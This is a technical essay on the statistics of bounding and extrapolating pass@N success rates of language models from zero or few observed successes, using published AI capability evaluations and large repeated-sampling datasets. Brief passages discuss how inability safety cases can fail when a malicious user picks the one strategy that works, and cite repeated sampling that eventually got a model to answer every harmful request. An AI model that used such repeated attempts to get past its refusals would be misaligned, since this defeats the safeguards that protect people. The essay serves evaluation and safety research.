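A low average pass@N does not rule out success on one particular task. The chance that N attempts at every task all fail is the product of the (1 - p_i)^N. This equals the probability of the observed result raised to the power N/n, and the data allow that probability to be as low as 5%. Hence

chance of at least one success on any task ≤ 1 - 0.05^(N/n).

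The number of tasks has dropped out. For 100 tasks with ten failures each, the two limits are far apart:

| Attempts at each task, N | Average pass@N at most | Chance that the model solves at least one of the 100 tasks, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 25.9% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 95.0% |
| 100 | 25.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 95.0% | nearly 100% |

The limit in the last column also applies to pass@N on the model's easiest task, because all of the model's undetected ability could be on that task. A user who knows which task it is needs only N attempts instead of 100N.

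To show that the average pass@10 over 100 tasks is at most 10%, an evaluator needs about 300 failures, or three per task. To show with the same confidence that pass@10 is at most 10% on each of those tasks, the evaluator needs 285 failures per task, or 28,500 in all.

Safety arguments usually need the claim that takes many attempts to support. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes one type of safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, called the inability argument. A red team lists strategies by which users or AI systems could cause unacceptable outcomes, then designs proxy tasks such that a model that can't do the tasks can't carry out the strategies either. The argument requires that the AI systems can't do the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning for them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an argument of the same type, which divides the inability claim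 into several capability red lines and gives evidence that the system crosses none of them.

If each strategy would be harmful on its own, a malicious user will choose the one that works. An average pass@N of 1% over 100 proxy tasks could mean that the model always succeeds at one of them, in which case the argument would fail. The average is the right measure if users' tasks resemble a random sample, or if the evaluator wants to know how many problems a model will solve. If the tasks are successive steps of a single attack, the attacker needs all of them, so a low upper bound on pass@N for one required step is enough.

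Developers may reply that proxy tasks are deliberately easier than the real task, so one success in 28,500 attempts would be no cause for alarm. That can be reasonable, but the argument then depends on the gap between the proxy and the real task, and no longer on the failures alone. The bound also covers only the tasks that the red team thought of. Even if those tasks were a random sample of 100 from a population of 1,000 strategies, the data would be consistent with the model carrying out roughly 30 of the strategies every time.

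### Priors on zero counts

With no successes, a Bayesian upper limit depends heavily on the prior. After 100 failures at one task, the 95% upper limits are:

| Method | p | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bound | 2.95% | 25.9% | 95.0% |
| Uniform prior | 2.92% | 25.7% | 94.8% |
| Jeffreys prior | 1.90% | 17.4% | 85.3% |
| Prior equivalent to 1 success and 999 failures | 0.27% | 2.7% | 23.9% |

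The uniform prior nearly reproduces the confidence bound, because it has the same effect as one additional failure. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near zero, so its limit is about a third lower. This relative gap remains as attempts increase, because both limits shrink in proportion to 1/n. *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* (Kerman, 2011) argues more generally that the distortion from conventional priors is largest when events are few and persists at every sample size.

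With the sceptical prior in the last row, 100 failures lower the upper limit on p only from 0.30% to 0.27%. The resulting upper limit of 23.9% on pass@100 therefore mostly reflects the prior.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* how much the upper limit depends on which supposedly neutral prior is used. They consider symmetric beta priors, which range from the uniform prior through Jeffreys to priors with almost all their weight near 0 and 1. After ten failures, the upper limits range from 23.8% down to values arbitrarily close to zero. They conclude that no prior is really noninformative here, and recommend using a prior that reflects what one actually knows. In their example, 167 patients received a new contrast agent without a serious reaction, and the known risk with the old agent was 0.15%. The rule of three gives an upper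 limit of 1.8%, while a prior centred on the old agent's risk gives 0.11%.

Their advice works well if there is something like the old agent to use as a reference. A uniform prior puts half its weight above p = 0.5, which is far too much for a task that no model has ever done. However, developers and their critics rarely agree on the right reference class for a new model, and after a run of failures the choice of reference class determines the answer. The confidence bound therefore seems the better headline figure, with a Bayesian result and its prior reported alongside it.

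Winkler and colleagues also warn that an upper limit is cautious only if high values are the dangerous ones. The newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder on a screening test that had previously given about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three for the false-positive rate, but 5.3% using their own estimate of that rate, so the "conservative" figure understated the danger to her. Similarly, in an argument that a new model adds little risk over an older one, an upper bound on the older model's success rate can make the increase look smaller than it is.

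The rule of three bounds the rate p, but people have also wrongly read it as a forecast that a second sample of the same size will contain at most three events. Tuyl and colleagues find that the confidence in this forecast should be between 87.5% and 93.75%, and propose a "Rule of Four" for the number of events.

How zero counts are handled can affect an estimate even after many attempts. Singh and Singh analysed 140 CodeContests programming problems, with 10,000 attempts per problem by a Llama 3 model. The model failed every attempt at 87 of the problems. The average pass@1000 is 28.7% if those 87 are treated as impossible, and 32.2% with Jeffreys estimates for every problem.

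### Published zeros

To apply these formulas to a published zero, a reader needs to know what was counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's was a count of challenges, with 30 attempts at each. In a Google report on Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if at least one of N attempts succeeded, with N between 5 and 30 depending on the challenge. For an unsolved Gemini challenge, the upper bound on p is 9.5% after 30 attempts and 45.1% after five. A reported 0% with no denominator supports no bound and may not be exactly zero.

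In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a September 2026 benchmark of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

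For each of these models, m is 68 and n is 1. The average pass@1 is at most 4.3%, pass@10 at most 35.6% and pass@100 at most 98.8%. The data are compatible with a model that would solve about 24 of the 68 conjectures given ten attempts at each, although nobody who follows the field would expect that many. The chance that repeating the run would yield at least one proof could be as high as 95%.

Lowering the upper bound on average pass@10 to below 10% would take five failures per conjecture and cost about $100,000 per model if every attempt used its full budget. A 10% upper bound on the chance of solving at least one of the 68 conjectures, with ten attempts at each, would take 285 failures per conjecture and cost about $5.8 million.

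A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures in the same test. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and varying agent setups. Counting these, Astra solved three more conjectures, numbers 1, 548 and 571. It had already disproved number 1 in the benchmark run, but at $405, over the cost limit. It proved 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each, after failing both in the benchmark run. Those proofs cost $363 and $617, so they would not have counted in the benchmark either. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) suggests that a later model that fails on a problem an earlier one solved is presumably weaker at mathematics. With one attempt per problem, this is weak evidence, because a single failure doesn't rule out a success rate as high as 95%.

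When every attempt fails, the resulting bound applies only to the model and setup that were tested. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*, according to the benchmark's web page (Epoch AI, 2026). No model had completed AISI's "The Last Ones" before Claude Mythos Preview did, and the earlier models' failures, however many, could not have bounded its success rate.

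The additional Astra attempts include another set of attempts that all failed. Adamczewski and Bloom report that 56 of the conjectures Astra never solved had between two and five completed attempts each, 172 in total. These conjectures are in the group because every attempt at them failed, so the group would show zero successes however capable the model was. Pooling the attempts as an ordinary sample would therefore give a misleading upper bound of 1.7% on the average success rate.

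The resulting error can be large. Suppose a model has p = 0.2 on each of 100 tasks and makes three attempts at each. It will fail all three on about 51 tasks. Pooling those 153 failed attempts gives an upper bound of 1.9% on p, about a tenth of the true rate. A valid bound has to include every task the evaluator attempted, including those with successes.

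## Extrapolating to more attempts without assuming anything about task difficulty

In the running example, a model solved 12 of 100 tasks with ten attempts at each, and the exact upper bound on its pass@10 is 18.7%. A determined user might make 100 attempts, or 1,000. The unbiased estimator can't be used for that many attempts, because ten attempts contain no subset of 100. Pass@10 still limits pass@100, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks.

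### A floor and a ceiling for pass@N

Suppose we know pass@n and want to bound pass@N for some N larger than n. For a task with success rate p, the probability that n attempts all fail is X = (1 - p)^n, and the probability that N attempts all fail is (1 - p)^N = X^(N/n). Averaged over the tasks, X is 1 - pass@n and X^(N/n) is 1 - pass@N. We therefore need to bound the average of X^(N/n) knowing only the average of X.

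X lies between 0 and 1, so raising it to a power above 1 never makes it larger. The average of X^(N/n) is therefore at most the average of X, so pass@n is a lower bound on pass@N.

The ceiling comes from Jensen's inequality. If a curve bends upward, the average of its values at several points is at least its value at the average point. The curve x^(N/n) bends upward, so the average of X^(N/n) is at least (1 - pass@n)^(N/n). Together, the two steps give

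pass@n ≤ pass@N ≤ 1 - (1 - pass@n)^(N/n).

The ceiling is exact when all tasks are equally hard, so that X is the same for every task. The floor is exact when the model either always solves a task or never does, so that X is always 0 or 1.

| pass@n | Ceiling for N = 10n | Ceiling for N = 100n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | about 100% |

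When the ceiling is small, it is close to the product of pass@n and N/n. For example, a 10% ceiling on pass@N when N is 100 times n requires a pass@n of about 0.1%. When that product reaches 3, the ceiling is at least 95%.

The bound that Bay and Yearick prove from the mean success rate is the special case n = 1. A larger n gives a tighter bound. For the mixed benchmark described earlier, whose true pass@100 is 20%, the bound is 99.997% when computed from pass@1, 89% from pass@10 and 36% from pass@50.

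The formula assumes that the N attempts are independent, but a user can coordinate them. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) studies samplers that do this without changing the probability of any single output. With such samplers, pass@N for one task can't exceed the smaller of Np and 1. When p is 1/N and N is large, independent attempts succeed at least once with probability about 63%, while this bound is 100%.

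### A bound for a finite sample

An evaluator doesn't know pass@n but can compute an exact bound on it from the number of solved tasks. Singh and Singh take the Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of tasks with no success in n attempts and apply the floor and ceiling to its ends. The resulting certificate holds at the stated rate for any number of tasks and any spread of difficulty.

In the running example, the one-sided limit on pass@100 is 1 - 0.813^10, or about 87%.

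| N | 95% upper bound on pass@N |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18.7% |
| 20 | 34% |
| 50 | 65% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 1,000 | indistinguishable from 100% |

If the true pass@10 is at most 18.7%, every row of the table is true, so the 95% confidence level applies to the whole table at once. The table also applies to the average over these particular 100 tasks, because the exact bound on pass@10 applies to that average and Jensen's inequality holds for any average. If no task had been solved, the same procedure would give the formula for zero successes.

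The two-sided version that Singh and Singh use gives a range of 6.4% to 89% for pass@100. Putting the observed 12% straight into the formula, without a confidence interval, gives 72%. That is an estimate of the upper bound, and it would be too low if the model was unlucky in the sample.

Testing more tasks lowers the bound only a little. If the model had solved 120 of 1,000 tasks, the bound on pass@100 would be about 77%. With an unlimited number of tasks and the same solve rate, it would fall only to 72%.

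This is because ten attempts per task provide almost no information about very low success rates. Suppose the model always solves the 12 tasks and has a success rate of one in a thousand on each of the other 88. There is a 41% chance that all 880 attempts at those 88 tasks would fail. But with 1,000 attempts per task, the model would solve 63% of them, and pass@1000 would be 68%. If the 88 tasks were impossible, pass@1000 would be 12%.

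### What n attempts per task can reveal

The floor and ceiling use only the number of tasks with no success. The count histogram also includes the number of tasks with one success, two successes and so on up to n. It contains everything the evaluator can learn from n attempts per task about an unlabelled collection of tasks.

The share of tasks with c successes is the average over tasks of C(n, c) p^c (1 - p)^(n - c). Multiplying this out gives powers of p up to p^n. The histogram therefore depends on the difficulty distribution only through its first n moments, which are the averages of p, p^2 and so on up to p^n. These moments can also be calculated from the histogram.

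With two attempts per task, for example, the share of tasks with two successes estimates the average of p^2, and the share with exactly one estimates twice the difference between the average of p and the average of p^2. Pass@3 is the average of 1 - (1 - p)^3 = 3p - 3p^2 + p^3, so it also depends on the average of p^3, which can't be estimated from two attempts per task.

Two benchmarks can therefore have the same histogram for two attempts per task and very different pass@100:

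| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 0.5 on 20% of tasks, 0 on 80% | 1 on 4.7% of tasks, 0.056 on 95.3% |
| No success in two attempts | 85% | 85% |
| One success | 10% | 10% |
| Two successes | 5% | 5% |
| pass@10 | 20% | 46% |
| pass@100 | 20% | 99.7% |

A third attempt per task would help to tell A from B, since all three attempts succeed on 2.5% of the tasks in A and 4.7% in B. With only two attempts per task, even a million tasks would not help.

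Singh and Singh's general identification theorem shows that, for every n and every N above n, there are two difficulty distributions with exactly the same histogram for n attempts but different values of pass@N. Adding tasks makes the histogram more precise, but identifying a further moment of the difficulty distribution requires more attempts per task.

The paper's example uses n = 64. In one benchmark, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the other, they take only a limited number of values, chosen by a classical rule for numerical integration so that the two distributions have the same first 64 moments. The share of tasks unsolved after N attempts falls slowly in the first benchmark, as 1/(N + 1), and eventually falls exponentially in the second.

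The same construction works for three attempts. Suppose half the tasks in one benchmark have a success rate of 0.211 and the other half have 0.789, while another benchmark has success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. In both benchmarks, a quarter of the tasks have no successes, a quarter have one, a quarter have two and a quarter have three. After 100 attempts, 1% of tasks remain unsolved in the benchmark with evenly spread rates, compared with less than one in a billion in the benchmark with two rates.

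Singh and Singh also build a pair of benchmarks that have identical histograms for 64 attempts, though one has five times as many nearly impossible tasks as the other. As N grows very large, its share of unsolved tasks approaches five times the other's. If a forecast fits a particular shape to the data, as the beta-binomial model in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) does, the missing moments come from that assumed shape.

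### Exceptions to the theorem

Some histograms determine pass@N for every N. If every task has p = 0.1, the average of p is 0.1 and the average of p^2 is 0.01, so the variance of p across tasks is 0.01 - 0.1^2 = 0. Two attempts per task on enough tasks therefore establish that all tasks are equally hard, and pass@100 must be 99.997%.

Benchmark A becomes an exception at three attempts. Its first three moments are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, so the average of p(p - 0.5)^2 is exactly zero. Since that expression is never negative, it must be zero for every task, so every task has p = 0 or p = 0.5. Pass@100 must therefore be 20%.

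This exactness disappears with a very small error in the histogram. If the first two moments stay the same but the share of tasks with three successes is 2.51% instead of 2.50%, the largest pass@1000 compatible with the histogram rises from 20% to 51%. This is because a benchmark in which four fifths of the tasks have p = 0.0005 now fits. Estimating the share of tasks with three successes to a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about 2.4 million tasks.

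Assuming a fixed number of difficulty levels also removes the ambiguity. According to *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models* (2016), a mixture of binomial distributions can be recovered if it is known to have K components and n, the number of attempts per task, is at least 2K - 1. Ten attempts per task are therefore enough for up to five levels. But an evaluator has little reason to believe that a real benchmark has five levels, and ten attempts can't rule out a sixth.

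The theorem concerns the histogram of a pool of tasks. Singh and Singh acknowledge that for a fixed list of labelled tasks, the distribution of each task's count formally identifies that task's p. This helps little in practice, because the evaluator sees only one count per task.

### Older work on the same problem

The same limit arises in educational testing, where in 1969 the psychometrician Frederic Lord studied how to estimate the distribution of examinees' true abilities from the number of questions each answered correctly. Examinees correspond to tasks, and questions to attempts. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) states the general result for such models, that n attempts per task determine only the first n moments of the hidden distribution. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) works through a case with two groups and two attempts, the same structure as benchmarks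 A and B. In that case, no amount of data recovers the true success rates and group sizes, whether the method is maximum likelihood or Bayesian.

Singh and Singh are not the only ones to apply this to language models. Milletarì and Kundu cite a 2026 manuscript by Pahan Dewasurendra, *Extrapolation is an assumption*, on confidence intervals and identification limits for pass@k beyond the observed number of attempts.

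### Using the tasks with exactly one success

The histogram can narrow the range of possible pass@N values considerably, but it can't determine pass@N exactly. Much of the information comes from the tasks the model solved exactly once.

The chance that a task still unsolved after k - 1 attempts is also unsolved after the next one never falls as k grows, because easier tasks tend to be solved first and the remaining ones are harder on average. Each attempt after the n-th therefore leaves at least as large a fraction of the remaining tasks unsolved as the n-th attempt did.

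That fraction comes straight from the histogram. Write q0 for the share of tasks with no success in n attempts and q1 for the share with exactly one. A task is unsolved after n - 1 attempts if it has no success at all, or if its only success came on the last attempt, which happens one time in n. The share unsolved after n - 1 attempts is therefore q0 + q1/n, and

pass@N ≤ 1 - q0 × (q0 / (q0 + q1/n))^(N - n).

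If q1 is zero, pass@N stays at pass@n. If most of the solved tasks have only one success each, the model is still solving new tasks at a steady rate, and the upper bound rises quickly with N. For benchmark B, this formula with n = 2 gives 99.7%, which is exactly its true pass@100.

To turn the formula into a confidence bound, the evaluator needs limits on both q0 and q1. Suppose that, in the running example, three of the 12 solved tasks had exactly one success. Splitting the 5% error allowance in half gives two 97.5% limits:

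- q0 is at least 80.0%, from 88 unsolved tasks out of 100.
- Of the 91 tasks with at most one success, three had one. The true proportion is at most 9.3%, so q1 is at most 0.103 times q0.

Each attempt after the tenth then leaves at least 98.98% of the unsolved tasks unsolved. After 90 more attempts, at least 0.80 × 0.9898^90, or 32%, of all tasks remain unsolved, so pass@100 is at most 68%. The bound from the number of unsolved tasks alone is 87%. If none of the 12 solved tasks had exactly one success, the bound would be 46%.

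If all 12 solved tasks had exactly one success, this bound would be 91%, worse than the simpler one, because the evaluator used half the error allowance on q1. Computing both bounds and reporting the lower one can fail more than 5% of the time, so the evaluator has to choose between them before seeing the results. The calculation also requires tasks drawn at random, since the limit on q1 relies on a binomial count. In the example with three single successes, it gives 99.997% at N = 1,000, so it is of little use for extrapolating by a factor of 100.

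### The range from the whole histogram

The remaining counts narrow the range further. Finding the smallest and largest pass@N among all difficulty distributions with the same first n moments is known as the truncated moment problem, which goes back to Felix Hausdorff's work of 1921. The resulting range, called the identified interval, consists of all values of pass@N that fit the histogram exactly.

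For even n, Singh and Singh show that each end of the interval comes from a distribution with only n/2 + 1 different success rates. The distribution that gives the lowest pass@N includes some tasks with p = 0. The distribution that gives the highest includes some tasks with p = 1. These tasks account for many of the observed successes, so the rest are spread thinly over the other tasks.

Benchmarks A and B are these two extremes for the histogram they share. If an evaluator made two attempts at each of an unlimited number of tasks, and 85% of tasks had no successes, 10% had one and 5% had two, pass@100 would lie between 20% and 99.7%. The share of unsolved tasks alone would give a range of 15% to 99.97%. Two attempts per task are too few for the full histogram to narrow the range much.

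### The 10,000-attempt dataset

To see how wide the range is on real benchmarks, one needs tasks with far more attempts than an ordinary evaluation makes. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran language models up to 10,000 times on each problem in sets of mathematics and programming problems, with all attempts independent. They call pass@N "coverage". They released the attempts as *Monkey Business*, which includes:

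- 128 problems from MATH, a set of harder mathematics word problems
- 127 from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, after they removed one with a wrong reference answer
- all 140 CodeContests test problems without images
- 130 problems for formal proof from MiniF2F

Their measurements show how far results on real benchmarks can fall below the upper bound. The table also includes a test with 250 attempts per issue on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues.

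| Model and tasks | Starting point | Ceiling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | pass@1 = 0.02% | pass@10,000: roughly 86% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | pass@1 = 0.27% | pass@10,000: about 100% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | pass@1 = 15.9% | pass@250: about 100% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | pass@100 = 82.9% | pass@10,000: about 100% | 98.4% |

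Real tasks are never equally hard, so the ceiling is too pessimistic to be useful as a forecast. But the distance between the ceiling and the measurement ranges from under two points to nearly 80 in these four cases, so knowing that tasks differ in difficulty isn't enough to determine how far below the ceiling a bound can safely go.

### Testing the intervals

Singh and Singh used the release to test what a smaller evaluation could have established about pass@1000. They chose four combinations of model and benchmark, all with Llama 3 models, and treated each task's success rate over 10,000 attempts as its true p. They then calculated the exact histogram an evaluator would get from 16 or 64 attempts at each of an unlimited number of such tasks, and derived the identified interval from it.

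They report the share of tasks unsolved. Converted to pass@N, their results are:

| Model and tasks | pass@16 | pass@1000 in the data | Identified interval, n = 16 | Identified interval, n = 64 | Exact 95% interval, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 66.9% | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% | 58.3% to 100% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 80.7% | 96.9% | 92.5% to 99.997% | 96.8% to 96.9% | 72.5% to 100% |
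| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 99.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% | 95.7% to 100% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 15.8% | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% | 10.1% to 100% |

The last column gives the certificate from the number of unsolved tasks, applied to simulated evaluations with as many tasks as the real benchmarks. Singh and Singh ran 20,000 simulations for each row and report the median limits. The true value was inside the interval in every simulation, as expected with such wide intervals. The upper limits of 100% are rounded. For CodeContests, the unrounded limit leaves about one task in ten million unsolved.

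The full histogram tightens the upper bound most on CodeContests. If an evaluator knows only that pass@16 is 15.8%, the lowest possible upper bound on pass@1000 is 99.998%. The full histogram for 16 attempts lowers that bound to 49.7%, and the full histogram for 64 attempts lowers it to 28.7%.

On MATH, the upper limits from 16 attempts are close to 100%, although the models leave 6.7% and 3.1% of problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The ends of the interval for the fraction of problems left unsolved differ by a factor of 183 for the smaller model and about 2,600 for the larger one.

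### Why some intervals are so narrow

In the GSM8K data, the interval is practically a single point, even though every failure that remains after 1,000 attempts comes from tasks that an evaluator would expect to make extrapolation difficult. These tasks have p between about 1/N and 1/n, or 0.1% and 1.6% for n = 64 and N = 1,000, so they usually show no success in n attempts but often do in N.

The intervals are narrower on GSM8K than on MATH because the remaining GSM8K failures come from one task. The model solved that task 13 times in 10,000 attempts and had a success rate above 20% on every other problem. A single hard task far from the others leaves a distinctive pattern in the histogram, so the exact moments locate it. On MATH, the remaining failures come from several tasks of varying difficulty.

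Singh and Singh tested this on invented benchmarks of 128 tasks. They kept nine hard tasks unchanged and varied the success rates of the 119 easy ones, always keeping them above 20%. The easy tasks are virtually certain to be solved within 1,000 attempts, so pass@1000 stayed the same. But the relative width of the interval varied by a factor of 28 with 16 attempts per task, and by a factor of more than 10^16 with 64. The moments are computed from all tasks together, so the success rates of the easy tasks affect how precisely an evaluator can separate out the hard ones. Singh and Singh conclude that neither the share of failures in the troublesome band nor the number of tasks in it reliably predicts the width.

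### Why the identified intervals aren't confidence intervals

The bounds on pass@1000 in the column for 64 attempts are within a fraction of a point of each other, but they apply only if the evaluator knows the histogram exactly. With 128 tasks, the evaluator can only estimate each share in the histogram, with a margin of error of several points. In the benchmark A example, an error of a hundredth of a point in one share raised the upper limit on pass@1000 from 20% to 51%.

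The numerical precision needed to compute the intervals hints at how sensitive they are. For 64 attempts, ordinary computer arithmetic, with about 16 significant digits, could not produce any of the intervals. Using 50 digits worked for two of the four cases, but the other two needed more. Singh and Singh used 120 digits and checked the results with 300. No sample of tasks determines a histogram nearly that precisely.

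Ordinary sampling noise can produce a histogram that no difficulty distribution fits exactly. If each of the 12 solved tasks in the running example had exactly one success, the sample's mean success rate would be 1.2%. The largest pass@10 possible with that mean is 11.4%, but the sample's pass@10 would be 12%, so the identified interval would be empty.

The intervals also depend on what the evaluator assumes about tasks with no success in 10,000 attempts. The CodeContests row is computed as if such problems were impossible. With the Jeffreys alternative described earlier, the 95% credible interval for pass@1000 runs from 30.9% to 33.0%, which excludes the 28.7% that the interval from 64 attempts seemed to settle on.

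A valid procedure would start with a joint confidence region for all the shares in the histogram, which is a set of histograms that contains the true one at least 95% of the time. The evaluator would then solve the moment problem for every histogram in the region and take the lowest and highest results. Singh and Singh describe this procedure but haven't carried it out. It would give narrower limits than the certificate in some cases, but nobody has shown how much narrower with about a hundred tasks. Until someone does, the certificate and the bound from tasks with exactly one success are safer for a claim with a stated confidence level.

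Singh and Singh's paper is a September 2026 preprint. They describe the four combinations as deliberate case studies, not a survey. Readers can directly check the short proofs for the floor, the ceiling and the certificate, but the numbers for the identified intervals depend on code that Singh and Singh plan to release on publication.

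## Extrapolating with a model of task difficulty

Without any assumption about task difficulty, ten attempts per task support only a loose upper bound on pass@100 and almost no bound on pass@1000. Evaluators who want a sharper figure usually assume that success rates follow a distribution from a particular family, fit it to the count histogram, and compute pass@N for any N. The estimate depends on how well the family describes the hardest tasks, and the sample contains the least information about those.

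### Why the average follows a power law

On a single task, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 - p)^N, so each further attempt multiplies it by the same factor. The average over a benchmark falls much more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that it is close to a power law, in which multiplying N by ten always divides the share of unsolved tasks by the same number. (They fitted the negative logarithm of pass@N, which is almost equal to the unsolved share once that share is small.)

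Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain how both can be true in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They plotted individual tasks from two datasets, 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, and confirmed that the failure rate on each task falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The power law appears only in the average across tasks, and it comes from the mix of tasks.

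After N attempts, a model has almost certainly solved the tasks whose per-attempt success rate p is well above 1/N and has probably failed at those with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/N. If success rates are uniform between 0 and 1, that share is 1/N, and the exact unsolved share is 1/(N + 1). If very hard tasks are more common than that, both shares shrink more slowly as N grows.

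Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the density of success rates close to zero is C p^(a - 1), for some constants C and a. Then for large N the unsolved share approaches

C × Γ(a) × N^(-a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in the average implies a power law in the left tail, the part of the difficulty distribution near zero. The exponent a depends on the left tail alone. If a is 1, ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many tasks unsolved. If a is 0.1, they leave 79% as many.

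This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception. When researchers repeatedly tried to get it to answer harmful requests, the share it had not yet answered fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attack had succeeded on every request within the sampling budget, so there was no left tail of nearly impossible requests to slow the decline.

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had already derived a power law by assuming that failure rates follow a beta distribution. His model gave an exponent of about 0.35 when fitted to the curves of Brown and colleagues, so halving the share of unsolved tasks takes about seven times as many attempts. Levi also tried an alternative model in which attempts at the same task are correlated and each new one adds less than the last, and it also matched the curves well at large N. A good fit to a pass@N curve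 is therefore weak evidence about how difficulty varies between tasks.

### The beta-binomial model

The usual choice of family is the beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b. Its density is

p^(a - 1) (1 - p)^(b - 1) / B(a, b),

where B(a, b), the beta function, is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean success rate is a/(a + b). Near zero the density is proportional to p^(a - 1), so a is also the exponent of the power law.

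The two parameters can describe a wide range of benchmarks. When a = b = 1, success rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. As a and b grow with their ratio fixed, all tasks approach the same difficulty. As both shrink towards zero, each task's success rate approaches either 0 or 1.

When attempts at a task are independent, the probability of c successes in n attempts at a randomly drawn task is

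C(n, c) × B(a + c, b + n - c) / B(a, b).

This is the beta-binomial distribution. To make a forecast, the evaluator takes three steps:

1. Count the successes c and attempts n for each task. Different tasks can have different n.
2. Find the a and b that maximize the product of the probabilities above over all tasks.
3. Compute the share of tasks that N attempts leave unsolved, which is B(a, b + N) / B(a, b), and subtract it from 1.

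The last formula is the average of (1 - p)^N over the beta distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 - p)^N only raises the exponent of (1 - p) from b - 1 to b + N - 1, so the integral is another beta function. The ratio is also equal to a simple product:

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × ... × (b + N - 1)/(a + b + N - 1).

After i failures at a task, the next attempt succeeds with probability a/(a + b + i). Each failure is evidence that the task is hard, which lowers the chance that the next one succeeds. For large N, the product falls in proportion to N^(-a).

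The maximization in step 2 has no closed form, but a computer does it almost instantly. Singh and Singh search over the logarithms of a and b from five starting points to guard against stopping at a local maximum. In their data, all five gave the same forecast.

Suppose nine of the 12 solved tasks in the running example had one success, two had two successes and one had three. The best fit is a ≈ 0.25 and b ≈ 15.6. It reproduces the observed pass@10 of 12% and predicts a pass@100 of 40% and a pass@1000 of 66%.

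A tutorial on repeated yes-or-no trials from Stan, a software project for Bayesian statistics, describes three ways to treat such data. Complete pooling assumes that all items are the same, no pooling assumes that they are unrelated, and partial pooling estimates from the data how similar they are. For pass@N, complete pooling gives the equal-difficulty ceiling. No pooling corresponds to a separate uniform prior on each task, which put the pass@10 of an unsolved task at 48%. The beta-binomial model is a form of partial pooling, and in the fitted example it puts that figure at 8%, because the results on the other tasks indicate that most tasks are hard.

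### What the assumption contributes

The next table shows five difficulty distributions that all have a pass@10 of 12%. The second column gives the expected number of tasks, out of 100, with exactly one success in ten attempts.

| Difficulty of tasks | Tasks with one success | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 11.3 | 12% | 72% | 100% |
| Beta with a = 1 | 10.7 | 12% | 58% | 93% |
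| Beta with a = 0.5 | 10.1 | 12% | 49% | 82% |
| Beta with a = 0.1 | 6.6 | 12% | 28% | 43% |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |

The evaluator can rule out some rows. If most of the solved tasks have a single success, tasks are not all-or-nothing. But the expected number of single successes differs by only about half a task between a = 1 and a = 0.5, far less than the noise in a sample of 100 tasks, while the forecasts for pass@1000 differ by 11 percentage points. The number of attempts needed to solve 90% of the tasks is 660 with a = 1, about 3,400 with a = 0.5 and almost 40 billion with a = 0.1.

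All the beta rows also assume a smooth left tail, but real benchmarks can have clusters of hard tasks. Suppose a tenth of the tasks have p = 0.01. This group contributes less than 1 percentage point to pass@10 but 6 points to pass@100 and 10 points to pass@1000. On a benchmark of 100 tasks with ten attempts each, the group has ten tasks, and there is a 37% chance that all 100 of their attempts fail, which would leave the evaluator with no sign that the group exists. A group with p = 0.001 is even harder to detect. If it made up 30% of the tasks, it would contribute 0.3 points to pass@10 and 19 points to pass@1000.

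### Power laws as a shortcut

The beta-binomial curve approaches a power law only as the number of attempts grows, so scaling the observed failure rate directly can give an impossible result. Under the power law with a = 1, ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many tasks unsolved. In the running example, ten attempts leave 88% of tasks unsolved, so a hundred would leave 8.8%, for a pass@100 of 91%. But if the true pass@10 is 12%, pass@100 can be at most 72%, its value when all tasks are equally difficult.

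Scaling from N = 10 applies the power law too early. For a = 1, the exact unsolved share is b/(b + N), which is close to a power law only when N is much larger than b. In the second row of the table, b is about 73, and the exact formula gives a pass@100 of 58%.

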